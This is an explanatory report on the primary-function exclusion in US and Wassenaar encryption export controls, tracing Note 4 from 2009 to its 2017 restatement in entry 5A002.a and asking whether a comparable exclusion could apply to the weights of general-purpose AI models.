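# Primary-function exclusions in encryption export controls and their use for general-purpose AI models

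## How export controls list encryption products and let some out

An export control requires a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Some controls cover weapons, and others cover dual-use items. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use controls. Its *Definitions of Terms* describes dual-use items as those with both commercial and military or proliferation applications. Proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of the missiles that carry them. BIS gives the example of a titanium-coated pump, which an engineer may have designed for a missile but which a factory can also use to move corrosive liquids.

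Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is dual-use because it provides the same service to a bank as to an arms smuggler. Governments control exports of many products that contain it, but in December 2009 the states that agree on these controls exempted many products that contain encryption but exist for some other purpose, such as refrigerators, games and inventory software. General-purpose AI models seem to pose a similar problem, since people mostly use them for ordinary work but some can also help with a cyberattack. Whether a similar rule could exempt them depends on how the encryption rule works, which is hard to understand without knowing the system of lists it belongs to.

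### From the Wassenaar lists to national law

The lists are mostly international in origin. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. Its members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and every EU country except Cyprus. China is not a member. The Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War body of 17 states that restricted sales to communist countries.

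According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, the members maintain a Munitions List with 22 main entries and a dual-use list with nine categories, which run from special materials to aerospace. Encryption falls under information security, which is Part 2 of Category 5; Part 1 covers telecommunications. The members change the lists by consensus at a meeting usually held each December, so a single state can block a change. States can also act alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that members at the 2024 meeting noted continuing national action on quantum computing, on which they had reached no consensus.

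The Arrangement is not based on a treaty and has no formal means of enforcing compliance, so its decisions don't bind exporters until a government writes them into its own law. In the European Union, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) does this for Wassenaar's controls and those of four other international agreements, and it applies directly in every member state. Adoption takes time. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the Commission had updated the list to match decisions from 2025, with a two-month scrutiny period still to run. The United States took about six months to adopt the 2009 encryption change. Each state also decides for itself whether to permit a particular sale, so governments using the same list can reach different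 decisions.

### How a US exporter classifies an item

The American version of the system is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. Each entry on the EAR's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category. The US list has Wassenaar's nine categories and adds a Category 0, mainly for nuclear items. The letter gives the type of item: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology, meaning know-how. So 5A002 is an entry for equipment in Category 5, 5D002 is the matching software entry, and 5E002 covers the knowledge of how to develop or make such items.

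The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* starts from five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing a weapons project.

1. **Scope.** The exporter checks whether the item is subject to the EAR at all. Published software and technology mostly are not, although some encryption software is an exception.
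2. **Classification.** The exporter finds the ECCN that describes the item. Companies may do this on their own or ask BIS, which has a duty to answer. Responsibility stays with the exporter either way, and a wrong classification does not excuse a missing license. An item that is subject to the EAR but that no entry describes gets the label EAR99, which the regulations call a "basket".
3. **Destination.** Each ECCN carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. The exporter looks these up in the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons. An X in the cell means that the sale needs a license unless an exception applies.
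4. **License exceptions.** These are standing permissions. If the sale meets the conditions of one, the exporter can ship without applying for a license.
5. **End user and end use.** Some prohibitions apply whatever the item is, for example on dealing with people whom BIS has denied export privileges, or on supporting weapons proliferation. License exceptions generally do not overcome them.

Suppose an Ohio company sells a file-encryption program that is too expensive and too technical for the retail market, and classifies it under 5D002. Items under that entry need a license for every destination except Canada, so the company can sell to a buyer in Toronto without one, provided the buyer and the use raise no problem. A sale to a bank in São Paulo needs a license or an exception, and the company would look first at License Exception ENC, the main one for encryption. In either city, a sale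 to someone on the denied list is unlawful without special authorization. If the product were instead a plain spreadsheet that no entry described, it would be EAR99 and could go to most places without a license, though the checks on embargoes, end users and end uses would still apply.

Taking an item off the list does not fully free it from export control, because EAR99 items remain subject to the prohibitions in the final step.

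### What the encryption entries cover, and why

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines cryptography as the discipline of transforming data to hide its content, prevent undetected changes to it, or prevent its unauthorized use. The transformation relies on a secret parameter, usually a key. In its overview of Category 5 Part 2, BIS divides items into those that use cryptography, those that protect information by other means, and those that defeat, weaken or bypass protection. Most of the entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the United States adds a few of its own.

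| Code | What it covers | Who sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5A002 | Equipment that uses cryptography, chiefly to keep data confidential | Wassenaar members |
| 5A003 | Protection without cryptography, such as cable systems that detect tapping | Wassenaar members |
| 5A004 | Equipment for defeating, weakening or bypassing information security | Wassenaar members |
| 5D002, 5E002 | The related software and technology | Wassenaar members |
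| 5A992.c, 5D992.c | Mass-market encryption hardware and software | United States alone |

The central entry, 5A002.a, covers items that meet four conditions. The item must use cryptography for data confidentiality, and its symmetric key must be longer than 56 bits or of equivalent strength. It must also fit one of four product descriptions and not fall under any of the "decontrol notes", which release particular kinds of product from the entry.

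The key-length condition excludes very few products from the controls. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a key at the 56-bit threshold has about 72 quadrillion, and each further bit doubles the number that a codebreaker might have to try. Ordinary commercial products now use 128 or 256 bits, so whether a product is controlled depends mostly on the product descriptions and the release notes.

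The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the reason for the controls in *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), the rule that brought the 2009 change into US law. Encryption keeps information secret, so people abroad may use it to harm law enforcement, foreign policy and national security. The government does not want its opponents to be able to "conceal hostile or criminal activities". BIS also recognized that businesses and public bodies legitimately need to protect sensitive information. The harm and the benefit come from the same function. Encryption that stops a thief from reading a message also stops the police, and no adjustment to the mathematics can change that.

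The United States used to treat encryption as a munition. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed cryptographic items from the US Munitions List, except those specifically designed, adapted or modified for military applications, so an item's purpose already helped determine which list it was on. A companion rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), added the removed items to the Commerce list. Both documents are dated December 30, 1996, though BIS in 2010 gave the date of the transfer as December 6. The transfer was a limited relaxation, because Commerce controlled the items both for national security and for a reason specific to them, "Encryption Items" (EI).

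### Three grounds for release

US rules now wholly or partly exempt encryption items from export controls on three grounds: how widely available the item is, who will receive it, and what it is for. These grounds are easy to confuse because a single product can qualify on more than one.

**Wide availability.** Hardware and software that would otherwise fall under 5A002 or 5D002 can move to the less restrictive entries 5A992.c and 5D992.c if they are mass-market products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Mass market* explains that items are reclassified "based on the way they are sold". Officials consider how many units the supplier sells and at what price, how much skill a user needs, the sales channels, the typical customer, and whether the supplier excludes anyone from buying. Reclassified items are subject only to anti-terrorism controls and need no license for most destinations.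 Some items, including certain network infrastructure and digital forensics products, cannot qualify however well they sell.

Publication can remove mass-market encryption software from the EAR entirely, whereas retail sale alone does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a smartphone app that meets the mass-market criteria, which is no longer subject to the EAR once the developer has classified it properly and offers it free to the public. Publishing software that remains under 5D002 does not by itself take it outside the regulations, although it would for most other software. The regulations make an exception for published object code (the compiled, machine-readable form) if the corresponding source code meets certain conditions.

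Whether License Exception ENC covers an export depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use, so the same product can need a license for one buyer and not for another. Under the 2010 rule, a company could send even the more strictly controlled encryption products to most end users in close ally countries as soon as it had filed a registration and a classification request. The rule also let companies export most encryption technology to non-government users outside the countries of highest concern, which BIS expected to cut license applications for such technology by about 60 percent. Tools that can penetrate and disrupt networks still needed a license when the buyer was a government outside the group of close allies.

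Some products are excluded because of their main function. This primary-function exclusion began in 2009 as Note 4 to Category 5 Part 2. In brief, the note removed an item from the controls if its main function was not security, computing, communication, information storage or networking, and its encryption only supported that main function. BIS said in 2010 that the effect was to focus the controls on encryption used for computing, communications, networking and information security. In their 2016 list changes, the Wassenaar members deleted the note and moved its test into the four product descriptions in 5A002.a, where it still applies. The United States made the same change in August 2017. The test does not depend on how many units are sold or who buys them.

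Availability and purpose are separate grounds for releasing a product from encryption controls. A free messaging app may be released because anyone can download it, even though people install it to communicate privately. A custom inventory system sold to six warehouses has never been available in shops, but it may be released because its purpose is to track stock. The two grounds sometimes overlap. For example, a component of a mass-market product can receive that product's lighter treatment only if information security is not the component's primary function.

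Purpose-built tools, which are designed for one sensitive task, are at the opposite extreme from the inventory system. Codebreaking software is the clearest example in this field. BIS defines cryptanalytic functions as those designed to defeat cryptographic mechanisms in order to extract passwords, keys or readable text. When it loosened many other controls in 2010, it kept every existing licensing requirement for items that perform these functions.

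### The question for AI models

The question about AI concerns release from control based on a product's purpose. A general-purpose AI model performs a wide range of distinct tasks and was not built for any one of them. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, for example, can each draft letters, write software, translate and explain chemistry. Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model. They are the natural object of an export control because they fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing hardware can run the model without further help from its developer.

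The United States briefly had an ECCN for certain model weights, 4E091. Going by the code, the weights were classed as technology, not software, in Category 4 (computers). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the entry in November 2026, along with most of the January 2025 rule that had created it. That rule "has never been enforced", according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). For US export law, the question is therefore mostly how to define a future control.

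An export control on general-purpose AI models would presumably respond to hazardous capabilities, meaning a model's ability to give serious help with a grave harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A developer could seek an exemption by comparing the model to a refrigerator that contains encryption, which escapes the encryption entries because its primary function is to keep food cold. The developer would say that a general-purpose model is made for writing, programming and answering questions, and that helping with an attack is only an incidental use. Could a government exempt the model on that ground?

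Making the argument requires explaining the primary function of a model built for no particular task, whereas a refrigerator's function is obvious. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only remove the model from the entry that described it. If no other entry described the model, it would be classified as EAR99, and its developer would still have to ask who was receiving the weights and what they intended to do with them.

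## The 2009 exclusion, its wording and its history

Ordinary products can easily fall under the encryption entries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identifying Encryption Items*, guidance on the 2010 rule, officials evaluate an item on any encryption it uses, even if the operating system or an outside library performs it. They also count encryption that an item contains but never uses. A program that tracks warehouse stock and relies on Windows to encrypt its database is therefore an encryption product under the list, even though customers buy it to track stock.

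Until October 2008, the maker of such a program generally had to submit it for a technical review and wait 30 days before exporting it without a license. The maker sent the review request to BIS and to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, the headquarters of the National Security Agency. In many cases the maker then had to report its sales twice a year.

Notes to entry 5A002 already moved a few kinds of equipment to the less restrictive entry 5A992. Note (b) covered consumer receivers for pay television. Note (c) covered equipment that used encryption only for purposes such as copy protection and gave the user no access to the encryption. Note (h) covered equipment for servicing mobile phones. None of these notes covered the warehouse program.

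### "Ancillary cryptography" in 2008

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) introduced a more general rule on October 3, 2008. It defined "ancillary cryptography" as cryptography in items that are "not primarily useful for" computing, communications, networking or information security. Its seven groups of examples included games, household appliances, factory robots, fire alarms, cars and supply-chain software. The definition applied regardless of key length or wireless range.

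The government had decided it did not need to review the encryption in these products, so their makers could skip the 30-day review and the sales reports. But the products stayed in Category 5 Part 2.

BIS expected the paperwork savings to be small. It estimated that the whole 2008 rule, which also dropped some other notifications and added countries to a favored list, would benefit the public by about $14,000 a year. Remaining in the category may have mattered more than the paperwork, because other governments pay attention to American classifications. In BIS's *Record of Public Comments* (2010), the network equipment maker Cisco complained that many products classified under 5A002 or 5D002 needed a license just to pass through Hong Kong, Singapore or the United Kingdom. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that many countries base their own encryption controls on the US entry but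 do not recognize US license exceptions. Neither comment was about refrigerators, but a refrigerator classified under 5A002 would presumably have met the same obstacles.

### The three conditions of Note 4

The Wassenaar members met on December 2 and 3, 2009. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *June 2010 Amendments to the Encryption Provisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (2010), they agreed to release items that met the ancillary cryptography criteria. They did this by adding Note 4 at the start of Category 5 Part 2. Under the note, nothing in the category applies to an item that incorporates or uses cryptography if the item meets three conditions:

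- **(a)** Its primary function or set of functions is none of the following: information security; a computer, including operating systems, parts and components; sending, receiving or storing information; or networking, including the running and management of networks.
- **(b)** Its cryptographic functionality is "limited to supporting" that primary function or set of functions.
- **(c)** When necessary, the exporter will give its national authorities details of the item on request, so that they can check the other two conditions.

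To meet condition (a), an exporter only has to show that its product's main purpose lies outside the four areas, not that the purpose is on an approved list. The computer clause also covers parts, so a processor chip made for laptops fails the condition even if encryption is a minor feature of the chip.

On its own, the clause on information would cover many products, including televisions, which receive information, and video recorders, which store it. The members therefore made exceptions for products that handle information in support of entertainment, mass commercial broadcasts, digital rights management (technology that stops people from copying films, music or software without permission) or medical records management. The exceptions for broadcasts and rights management seem to carry over the old notes (b) and (c), which Note 4 replaced. The medical exception supplements an existing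 rule that keeps equipment specially designed for medical treatment out of the category, because a hospital's records system mainly stores information and does not obviously count as treatment equipment.

These exceptions apply only to the clause on information, so a laptop is still a computer even if its owner uses it only to watch films. The exceptions also do not cover ordinary communication. BIS's examples of excluded products include video recording and playback but not videoconferencing.

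Condition (b) could disqualify a refrigerator with a secure telephone in its door, because the telephone's encryption does not help keep food cold. Condition (c) lets the exporter make the first judgment, which officials can then check.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the scope of Note 4 as "coextensive" with that of the 2008 provision, although the wording differs. Note 4 depends on an item's primary function rather than on what the item is primarily useful for. It also mentions storing information and has a separate condition about what the encryption supports, neither of which appeared in the 2008 definition. BIS evidently thought that the older wording already implied both. If so, the members in 2009 took an existing test that had excused products from paperwork and used it to release them altogether.

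The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2009) records that the participating states deleted the old notes (b), (c) and (h) because Note 4 now covered them, and added a "Statement of Understanding" to clarify the new note's scope. The US version of the statement confirms that everything in the three old notes falls within Note 4, including equipment for servicing mobile phones, which an official might otherwise have classed as communications equipment.

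### BIS's reason and its examples

The United States adopted Note 4 on June 25, 2010, through an interim final rule that took effect immediately, with 60 days for public comment. BIS explained that the government had determined the excluded items were not "of national security concern due to their encryption functionality". This determination covered only the encryption in products such as cameras and robots, not whether the products were harmless in other respects. BIS did not set out the analysis behind it.

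BIS illustrated the note with 16 groups of examples. The first seven come almost word for word from the 2008 rule. The other nine are:

- televisions, disc players and video recorders
- online media guides and the protection of commercial content
- medical systems, including diagnosis, patient scheduling and the confidentiality of records
- software for teaching and testing
- tools for mining, weather monitoring, mapping and similar work
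- scientific visualization and simulation
- "data synthesis" tools for the social sciences, such as economic forecasting and opinion polling
- protection of intellectual property in software and hardware designs
- computer-aided design.

Several of these groups consist of software that does little except process information. An economic forecasting program takes in data and calculates, yet BIS did not treat it as a computer or part of one, probably because it has a specific purpose. BIS described the primary function as the "obvious, or main, purpose of the item", which for this program is forecasting. An operating system exists mostly to let other programs run, and Note 4 expressly leaves it under control. BIS also gave scientific simulation tools as an example of excluded software, but withheld the exclusion from those for computing, networking or cryptanalysis.

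### What leaving the category does and does not do

The old notes to 5A002 moved products to 5A992, which is also in Category 5 Part 2, whereas Note 4 removes them from the category. Products left the category on the day the rule took effect if exporters or BIS had classified them as ancillary cryptography, or if they had been in 5A992 or its software counterpart because of the three old notes. Exporters then had to reclassify them.

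That new classification can still lead to a license requirement. BIS gave the example of a camera system with encryption, which the exporter must check against Category 6, which covers sensors and lasers. If the camera's imaging performance matches an entry there, the controls in that entry apply as they would to a camera without encryption. The exporter of a chemical analysis program has to check Category 2, on materials processing. A refrigerator matches nothing elsewhere on the list, so it becomes EAR99, and only the general prohibitions apply to it.

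The exclusion also does not automatically cover the encryption components, source code and technology used to make an excluded item, which the Bureau of Industry and Security warned may remain under Category 5 Part 2. Suppose a company ships finished refrigerators abroad as EAR99. If it later sends the encryption module's source code to a foreign contractor, it has to classify that code separately, because the module itself does not keep food cold.

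BIS expected the June 2010 rule as a whole to cut technical reviews by about 70 percent. Little of that reduction can have come from Note 4, because ancillary items had needed no review since 2008. Most of it came from a separate change that let companies register with BIS and then classify less sensitive encryption products themselves. Note 4 added a release from the category and from the foreign controls that could follow from a 5A002 classification.

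### What the technology industry said in 2010

Three trade groups discussed the note in their comments to BIS, and all three welcomed it but wanted it to go further. The Alliance for Network Security, whose ten members included Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, wrote that it significantly reduced the burden on exporters of the affected items. TechAmerica, which represented 1,500 technology companies, called the use of such a note "very useful" but considered this version "highly limited" for the information and communications industry. Computers, operating systems and their components did not benefit from it, even where encryption was a secondary feature.

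The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members accounted for nearly 90 percent of US chip production, made the most detailed case. Chips had become so capable that manufacturers could add strong encryption at almost no cost, and customers increasingly expected it. Most processors had been free of license requirements for years, but adding encryption brought them back under control. The association argued that this made no sense, because adding encryption to a general-purpose processor did not change its primary function.

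The association proposed releasing "general purpose" chips from the encryption and national security controls while keeping those controls on chips dedicated to information security. In a March 2010 paper, it proposed that a chip qualify as general purpose if its maker designed it to be so, if it could go into more than one type of end product, or if it could perform several functions within one product. Elsewhere in its comments, in discussing weapons components, the association wrote that being able to perform a function is not the same as being specially designed for it.

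An AI developer seeking an exemption would argue in much the same way. But Note 4 did not help the chip makers, because computers and their parts are among the items that don't qualify. A plausible reason is that a computer's encryption, unlike a refrigerator's, can protect anything its owner chooses, including messages that a government wants to read.

The association's proposal also set conditions beyond the chip's purpose. The encryption algorithm had to be publicly available, users had to be unable to change it easily, and the chip had to be on general sale without restriction. The association described the proposal as an extension of mass-market treatment. Much of its argument was therefore that controlling these chips was futile, since foreign manufacturers could put the same public algorithms into their own. This argument depends on availability and would fail for a product that only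 a few companies could make.

TechAmerica and the Alliance proposed rewriting Note 4 altogether so that Category 5 Part 2 would apply only to items that had information security as their primary function and that would otherwise fall under the categories for computers, telecommunications or navigation. The Alliance drafted this as a US submission to Wassenaar's 2011 review of the lists. Both groups warned that as more products came to need encryption, Category 5 Part 2 would "inevitably swallow" much of the categories for computers and telecommunications. TechAmerica added that exporters, afraid of violating the rules by accident, still asked suppliers for official BIS classifications, even for components in which encryption was secondary.

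BIS's record lists only six submissions, none from a maker of appliances, cars or medical equipment. The comments are good evidence of the limits of the note's scope, but they show very little about how well it worked for the companies it was meant to help.

### The restatement in 5A002.a

The present wording of the exclusion dates from the Wassenaar meeting of December 2016 and entered US law through a BIS final rule in mid-August 2017. Export Law Blog's *BIS Implements Wassenaar’s Note 4 Amendment* (2017), written by Clif Burns on August 24 of that year, traces where each part of the old note went:

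| Note 4 | Entry 5A002.a since 2017 |
| --- | --- |
| Information security | a.1: items with information security as a primary function |
| Networking | a.2: digital communication or networking systems, equipment or components |
| Sending and receiving information | Apparently a.2, as digital communication |
| Computers and their parts | a.3: computers, other items with information storage or processing as a primary function, and components |
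| Operating systems | The software entry, 5D002 |
| Storing information | a.3 |
| Encryption limited to supporting the primary function | a.4: certain other items in which encryption supports a non-primary function |

The old note covered every item that used cryptography and then excluded some, whereas the new entry covers only the items it describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this stating the note "in a positive manner" and says the change does not affect the note's scope.

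That assurance matters because the wording changed in ways that could alter the result. Note 4 referred to computers, whereas paragraph a.3 also covers items with information "processing" as a primary function. Read literally, this would include the economic forecasting program that BIS had listed as excluded in 2010. If the scope is the same, "processing" must have a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. A similar problem would arise for an AI model, since everything it does can fairly be described as processing information. The four paragraphs also omit the exceptions for entertainment, broadcasts, digital rights management and medical records. A company that sells video recorders, which store information, would seem to depend on BIS's statement that the scope has not changed.

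Burns questioned why the members would rewrite the rule if they did not want to change anything. Burns expected the new version to be harder to explain to clients, particularly software engineers, who already found it difficult to accept that a program counts as an encryption item when the operating system does the encrypting. Email and file-transfer programs had clearly failed the old test because their purpose was to send and receive information. Under the new text, one has to assume that they count as "digital communication". Burns also doubted that condition (b) had ever applied to much, found it unclear what its replacement in a.4 would catch, and mocked the official example, a mobile phone built into a car. This is one practitioner's early reaction. Burns complained about clarity and did not identify any product whose status had changed.

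In 2010 the technology companies asked for positive wording to narrow the entry's coverage. They eventually got the wording, but not the narrower coverage. The entry still includes computers, networking equipment and their components, whether or not information security is their primary function.

Other members use closely related texts. The European Union's list has the same entry number, 5A002, and the same four descriptions. Canada adds its own prefix to the Wassenaar numbers, so its entry is 1-5.A.2. Under a general note in Global Affairs Canada's *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2024), exporters are also to consider information security functions under Category 5 Part 2 even when they are only "functions of other items". A Canadian refrigerator maker therefore has to read the encryption entries before concluding that none of them describes its product.

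## What counts as a primary function

The exclusion depends on the phrase "primary function", which the control list does not define. Double quotation marks around a term in the EAR mean that the regulations define it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) explains. In entry 5A002.a, "information security" has these marks but "primary function" does not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to defining "primary function" in the explanation it published with the 2010 rule, which describes it as the "obvious, or main, purpose of the item" and "the function which is not there to support other functions". BIS repeats both ideas in its current guidance, *5A002 a.1-a.5*, and applies them to a handful of products, and these examples are more informative than the definition.

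### Two tests in one definition

The two sentences describe different tests. Under one, an item's primary function is the obvious reason for having it, while under the other, it is the function that is not a means to any of the item's other functions.

BIS treats these as equivalent, and for simple products they give the same answer. Its example is a vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda. The machine's obvious purpose is to sell drinks. Selling drinks is also the function that the message supports, because the message gets the machine refilled so that it can keep selling. The vending machine therefore falls outside the entry.

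The tests give different results when the most noticeable thing an item does is a means to something else. Suppose a taxi company gives its drivers a handset that exchanges encrypted messages with the dispatcher and does nothing else. Most people would say the handset is for messaging, so on the prominence test it is communications equipment and remains controlled. But the company uses the messages to get cabs to passengers, so on the means-and-ends test the handset's function is dispatching taxis. That is not one of the listed functions, so the exclusion applies.

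The two tests can also give different answers when a minor function supports no other function. In the Export Law Blog, Clif Burns gives the example of the television spy Maxwell Smart's shoe phone. The shoe is for walking, and making calls doesn't help anyone walk. Because neither function supports the other, the means-and-ends test doesn't identify a primary function, whereas under the prominence test the primary function is walking.

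For cases like the shoe, the entry itself favors prominence. Paragraph a.4 deals with encryption that supports a "non-primary function", and BIS's examples of such functions are phone calls in a car and web browsing on an exercise bike. Neither one supports the driving or the exercise, so a minor function evidently does not become primary just by being independent. (Burns thought that a.4 would still catch the shoe, on the assumption that its phone used non-standard cryptography.)

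BIS's closest example to the taxi handset is an app that lets a local car shop's customers exchange secure messages with their mechanic, and it supports judging the handset by what its communications are for. The customer presumably sees something much like a chat window, but BIS puts the app outside the entry because it uses communications "only in the context of vehicle repair". Together, the examples suggest a rough procedure of setting aside the minor functions and then asking what the remaining ones are for. BIS has not described any such order of steps, so the handset's maker would have good reason to ask for an official classification.

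The means-and-ends test also needs a limit on how far to trace a function's purpose. "Other functions" most naturally means other functions of the same item. The vending machine fits that reading because it sells drinks, but the repair app does not, because the mechanic repairs the car. For the app, BIS counted what the user does with the product. If that is allowed, nearly every function supports another one. People use ordinary chat apps to arrange dinners and run businesses, and hardly anyone buys a laptop for the sake of computing. Yet BIS looks no further than communication when it classifies a chat app. The difference seems to be that a chat app serves no particular activity, so there is no further purpose to name.

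### Function, capability, use and intention

A product's capabilities determine whether it counts as an encryption item in the first place. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Part 2—“Information Security”*, a control list with nearly the same text for 5A002, covers cryptographic capability that "is usable or can be made usable". The Bureau of Industry and Security also counted unused encryption.

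The primary-function test then excludes some of these products from control. A product's primary function is narrower than what it is capable of doing. Someone could probably rewrite a vending machine's software to relay private messages, but BIS does not consider this possibility. If it did, very few products with a processor and a network connection would qualify for the exclusion. The 2008 wording, "not primarily useful for", was a little closer to capability, because a product can be useful for tasks it wasn't made for, though BIS gave the two wordings the same scope.

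An item's primary function also differs from what particular buyers do with it. BIS tells exporters to look at the main purpose that the vending machine "would be used for", which refers to the expected use of that kind of product. If a garage used an ordinary chat app only to discuss repairs, it would still be a chat app. Evidence of use matters more for mass-market treatment, where the Hong Kong list allows officials to consider a product's typical use. None of BIS's examples of primary function relies on sales or usage figures, which would often be unavailable because an exporter has to classify a new product before anyone abroad has used it.

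The maker's intention matters more. BIS describes the products it releases from control as "designed for" a utility meter or a car shop. But in most of its examples, that intention also limits what the product can do. The 2008 definition included both, with examples of items "specially designed and limited to" uses such as games or household appliances.

Suppose a company installs reading lessons on an ordinary laptop and advertises it as a literacy trainer. The company may sincerely intend that use, but the owner can still use it for email, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presumably treat it as a laptop. The Semiconductor Industry Association took a similar view of weapons components in the 2010 comments BIS collected. It wrote that a "specifically designed" item should have a single purpose and not lend itself to multiple applications. It wanted both evidence of the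 designers' intent and a direct relationship to the weapon's function.

The repair app has the weakest limit of the examples. BIS describes it as being for messages between the customer and the mechanic about the vehicle, but mentions no restriction on what they can write, so they could presumably use it to discuss anything.

### Narrow products and broad ones

BIS's other examples come in pairs, each with a broad product that stays in the entry and a narrow one that does not.

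The clearest contrast is between an ordinary laptop and a child's learning laptop that connects securely to only one specified website, for literacy lessons. BIS says that the learning laptop's primary function is "specific to literacy training" and that it is not a computing item. The ordinary laptop is a computing item because its main function is "to provide general purpose computing". Both are computers in the everyday sense and both use encryption, but the learning laptop's functions all serve one end use.

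The other hardware pair is two communications chips. One provides secure Wi-Fi connections in a cell phone, and BIS keeps it in the category as a "general purpose communications chip". The other goes into a utility meter and can connect securely only with specific meter readers. BIS says this chip "could be" outside the entry, which is more cautious than its wording for the laptop or the vending machine.

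Some caution is understandable, because both chips only communicate. The meter chip doesn't measure electricity or water, so its specific purpose comes entirely from the equipment around it. If the prominence test were the only test, both chips would be communications equipment.

Similarly, in software, an instant messaging app for text, images and video is in the category because it provides communications, whereas a repair app communicates for another purpose.

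BIS also treats databases and inventory software differently, but does not discuss the difference. It gives databases as an example of items covered by a.3, the paragraph on computers and information storage or processing, and puts inventory software outside the entry. An inventory program is largely a database already set up to track stock. A customer can use a general database for that, but also for payroll or a list of informants.

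In each pair, the two products use similar technical means, but the narrow one does less. A maker can therefore sometimes qualify for the exclusion by removing features, and it can lose the exclusion by adding them. If the next version of the learning laptop gave access to the whole web, BIS would presumably classify it as an ordinary computer, even if children still spent most of their time on the reading lessons.

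A specific purpose helps a product qualify for the exclusion only if that purpose lies outside the listed areas. A firewall, a file-encryption program and a fax machine each have one clear purpose and are no less specialized than a vending machine, but BIS gives all three as examples of what the entry covers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association had argued almost the reverse of BIS's position on chips. It said that "general purpose" was a well-understood term in the industry and ensured that a chip was not specialized for encryption of the kind found in military or government systems. The association thus found generality reassuring, while BIS gives it as the reason for keeping the Wi-Fi chip under control. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the association was worried about chips specialized for encryption, whereas BIS's specialized chip reads meters. Knowing that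 a chip is specialized is little help without knowing what it is specialized for.

### Items with several main functions

Note 4 referred to an item's "primary function or set of functions". The words "or set of functions" allowed the maker of a combined printer, copier and scanner to name all three functions instead of having to choose one as primary. BIS's 2010 examples of excluded items include printing, reproduction and imaging, so this machine qualified.

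The phrase is harder to apply when only some of an item's main functions are on the list. For example, a single device could be both a firewall and a coffee maker, with neither function subordinate to the other. On one reading of Note 4, the device would not be controlled, because making coffee and filtering network traffic, taken as a whole, are not information security. On another reading, one listed function is enough, so the firewall would keep the device under control.

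The current wording supports the stricter reading, at least for some functions. Paragraph a.1 covers items that have information security as "a primary function", and a.3 uses the same phrase for information storage and processing. The word "a" implies that an item can have several primary functions and that one listed function is enough for the paragraph to apply. If the restatement left the scope of Note 4 unchanged, as the Bureau of Industry and Security maintains, the stricter reading must have been correct from the start. It is also more sensible, since otherwise a company could exempt a firewall from the controls by adding an unrelated primary function.

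The word "a" is weak support for this reading, and BIS does not use it consistently. In its guidance, BIS says at one point that an item must have information security as "a primary function", and soon afterwards describes the same paragraph as covering items "whose primary function is" information security. The older phrase, "primary function or set of functions", still appears in the rule on components of mass-market products.

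A laptop maker might argue that writing letters, playing games and editing photographs, none of which is a listed function, together make up the laptop's primary set of functions. BIS's guidance implies that this argument would fail. BIS says that an ordinary laptop "provides a general set of features", while the learning laptop has functions "targeted to a certain end use". It treats the ordinary laptop's many uses as one function, general-purpose computing. An exporter seems able to rely on a set of functions when they are few or serve a common end, but BIS does not say how many or how varied the uses must be to count as general-purpose computing.

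Ordinary office software is a less clear case. The 2008 rule listed word processing, databases and financial applications as examples of mass-market encryption products, so BIS then regarded at least some of these programs as encryption items. The rule also listed games there, but it gave games as an example of ancillary cryptography as well. BIS's examples therefore help more with clear cases than with a word processor, which has an obvious purpose but can produce almost any kind of document.

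### Whether generality is the reason computers stay controlled

A general-purpose computer does not qualify for the exclusion, but it may not need an export license. Laptops sold at retail can qualify for mass-market treatment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Decontrol* also sets out, as note (i), a separate release for general-purpose computers and servers. Their encryption must use only published or commercial standards. It must also be integral to a mass-market processor, be integral to an operating system outside the encryption controls, or do no more than help administer the machine. These conditions concern how ordinary the encryption is, not the computer's purpose, so a computer with many uses can still qualify.

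One could object that generality has little to do with the primary-function test either. The members wrote "a computer" into Note 4's list of functions that do not qualify, and a laptop is a computer. On this view, the laptop fails because its function is on the list, as the firewall's is.

The text gives this objection considerable support. Note 4 never used the words "general purpose". Narrow products in the listed areas, such as the fax machine, stay under control, while versatile products outside those areas do not. BIS puts robotics outside the entry without asking whether each robot has a single task, even though a factory robot might weld, paint and pack. It does the same for most scientific visualization software, which can serve many sciences. If BIS regarded generality itself as suspicious, it would presumably have hesitated to exclude these products.

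But the objection cannot explain why BIS releases the learning laptop, which also computes, as do inventory programs and factory equipment controllers. If computing were enough to disqualify a product, none of these would qualify. BIS can release them only by reading "computer" as something like "general-purpose computer", and it says almost exactly that when it explains its treatment of the ordinary laptop.

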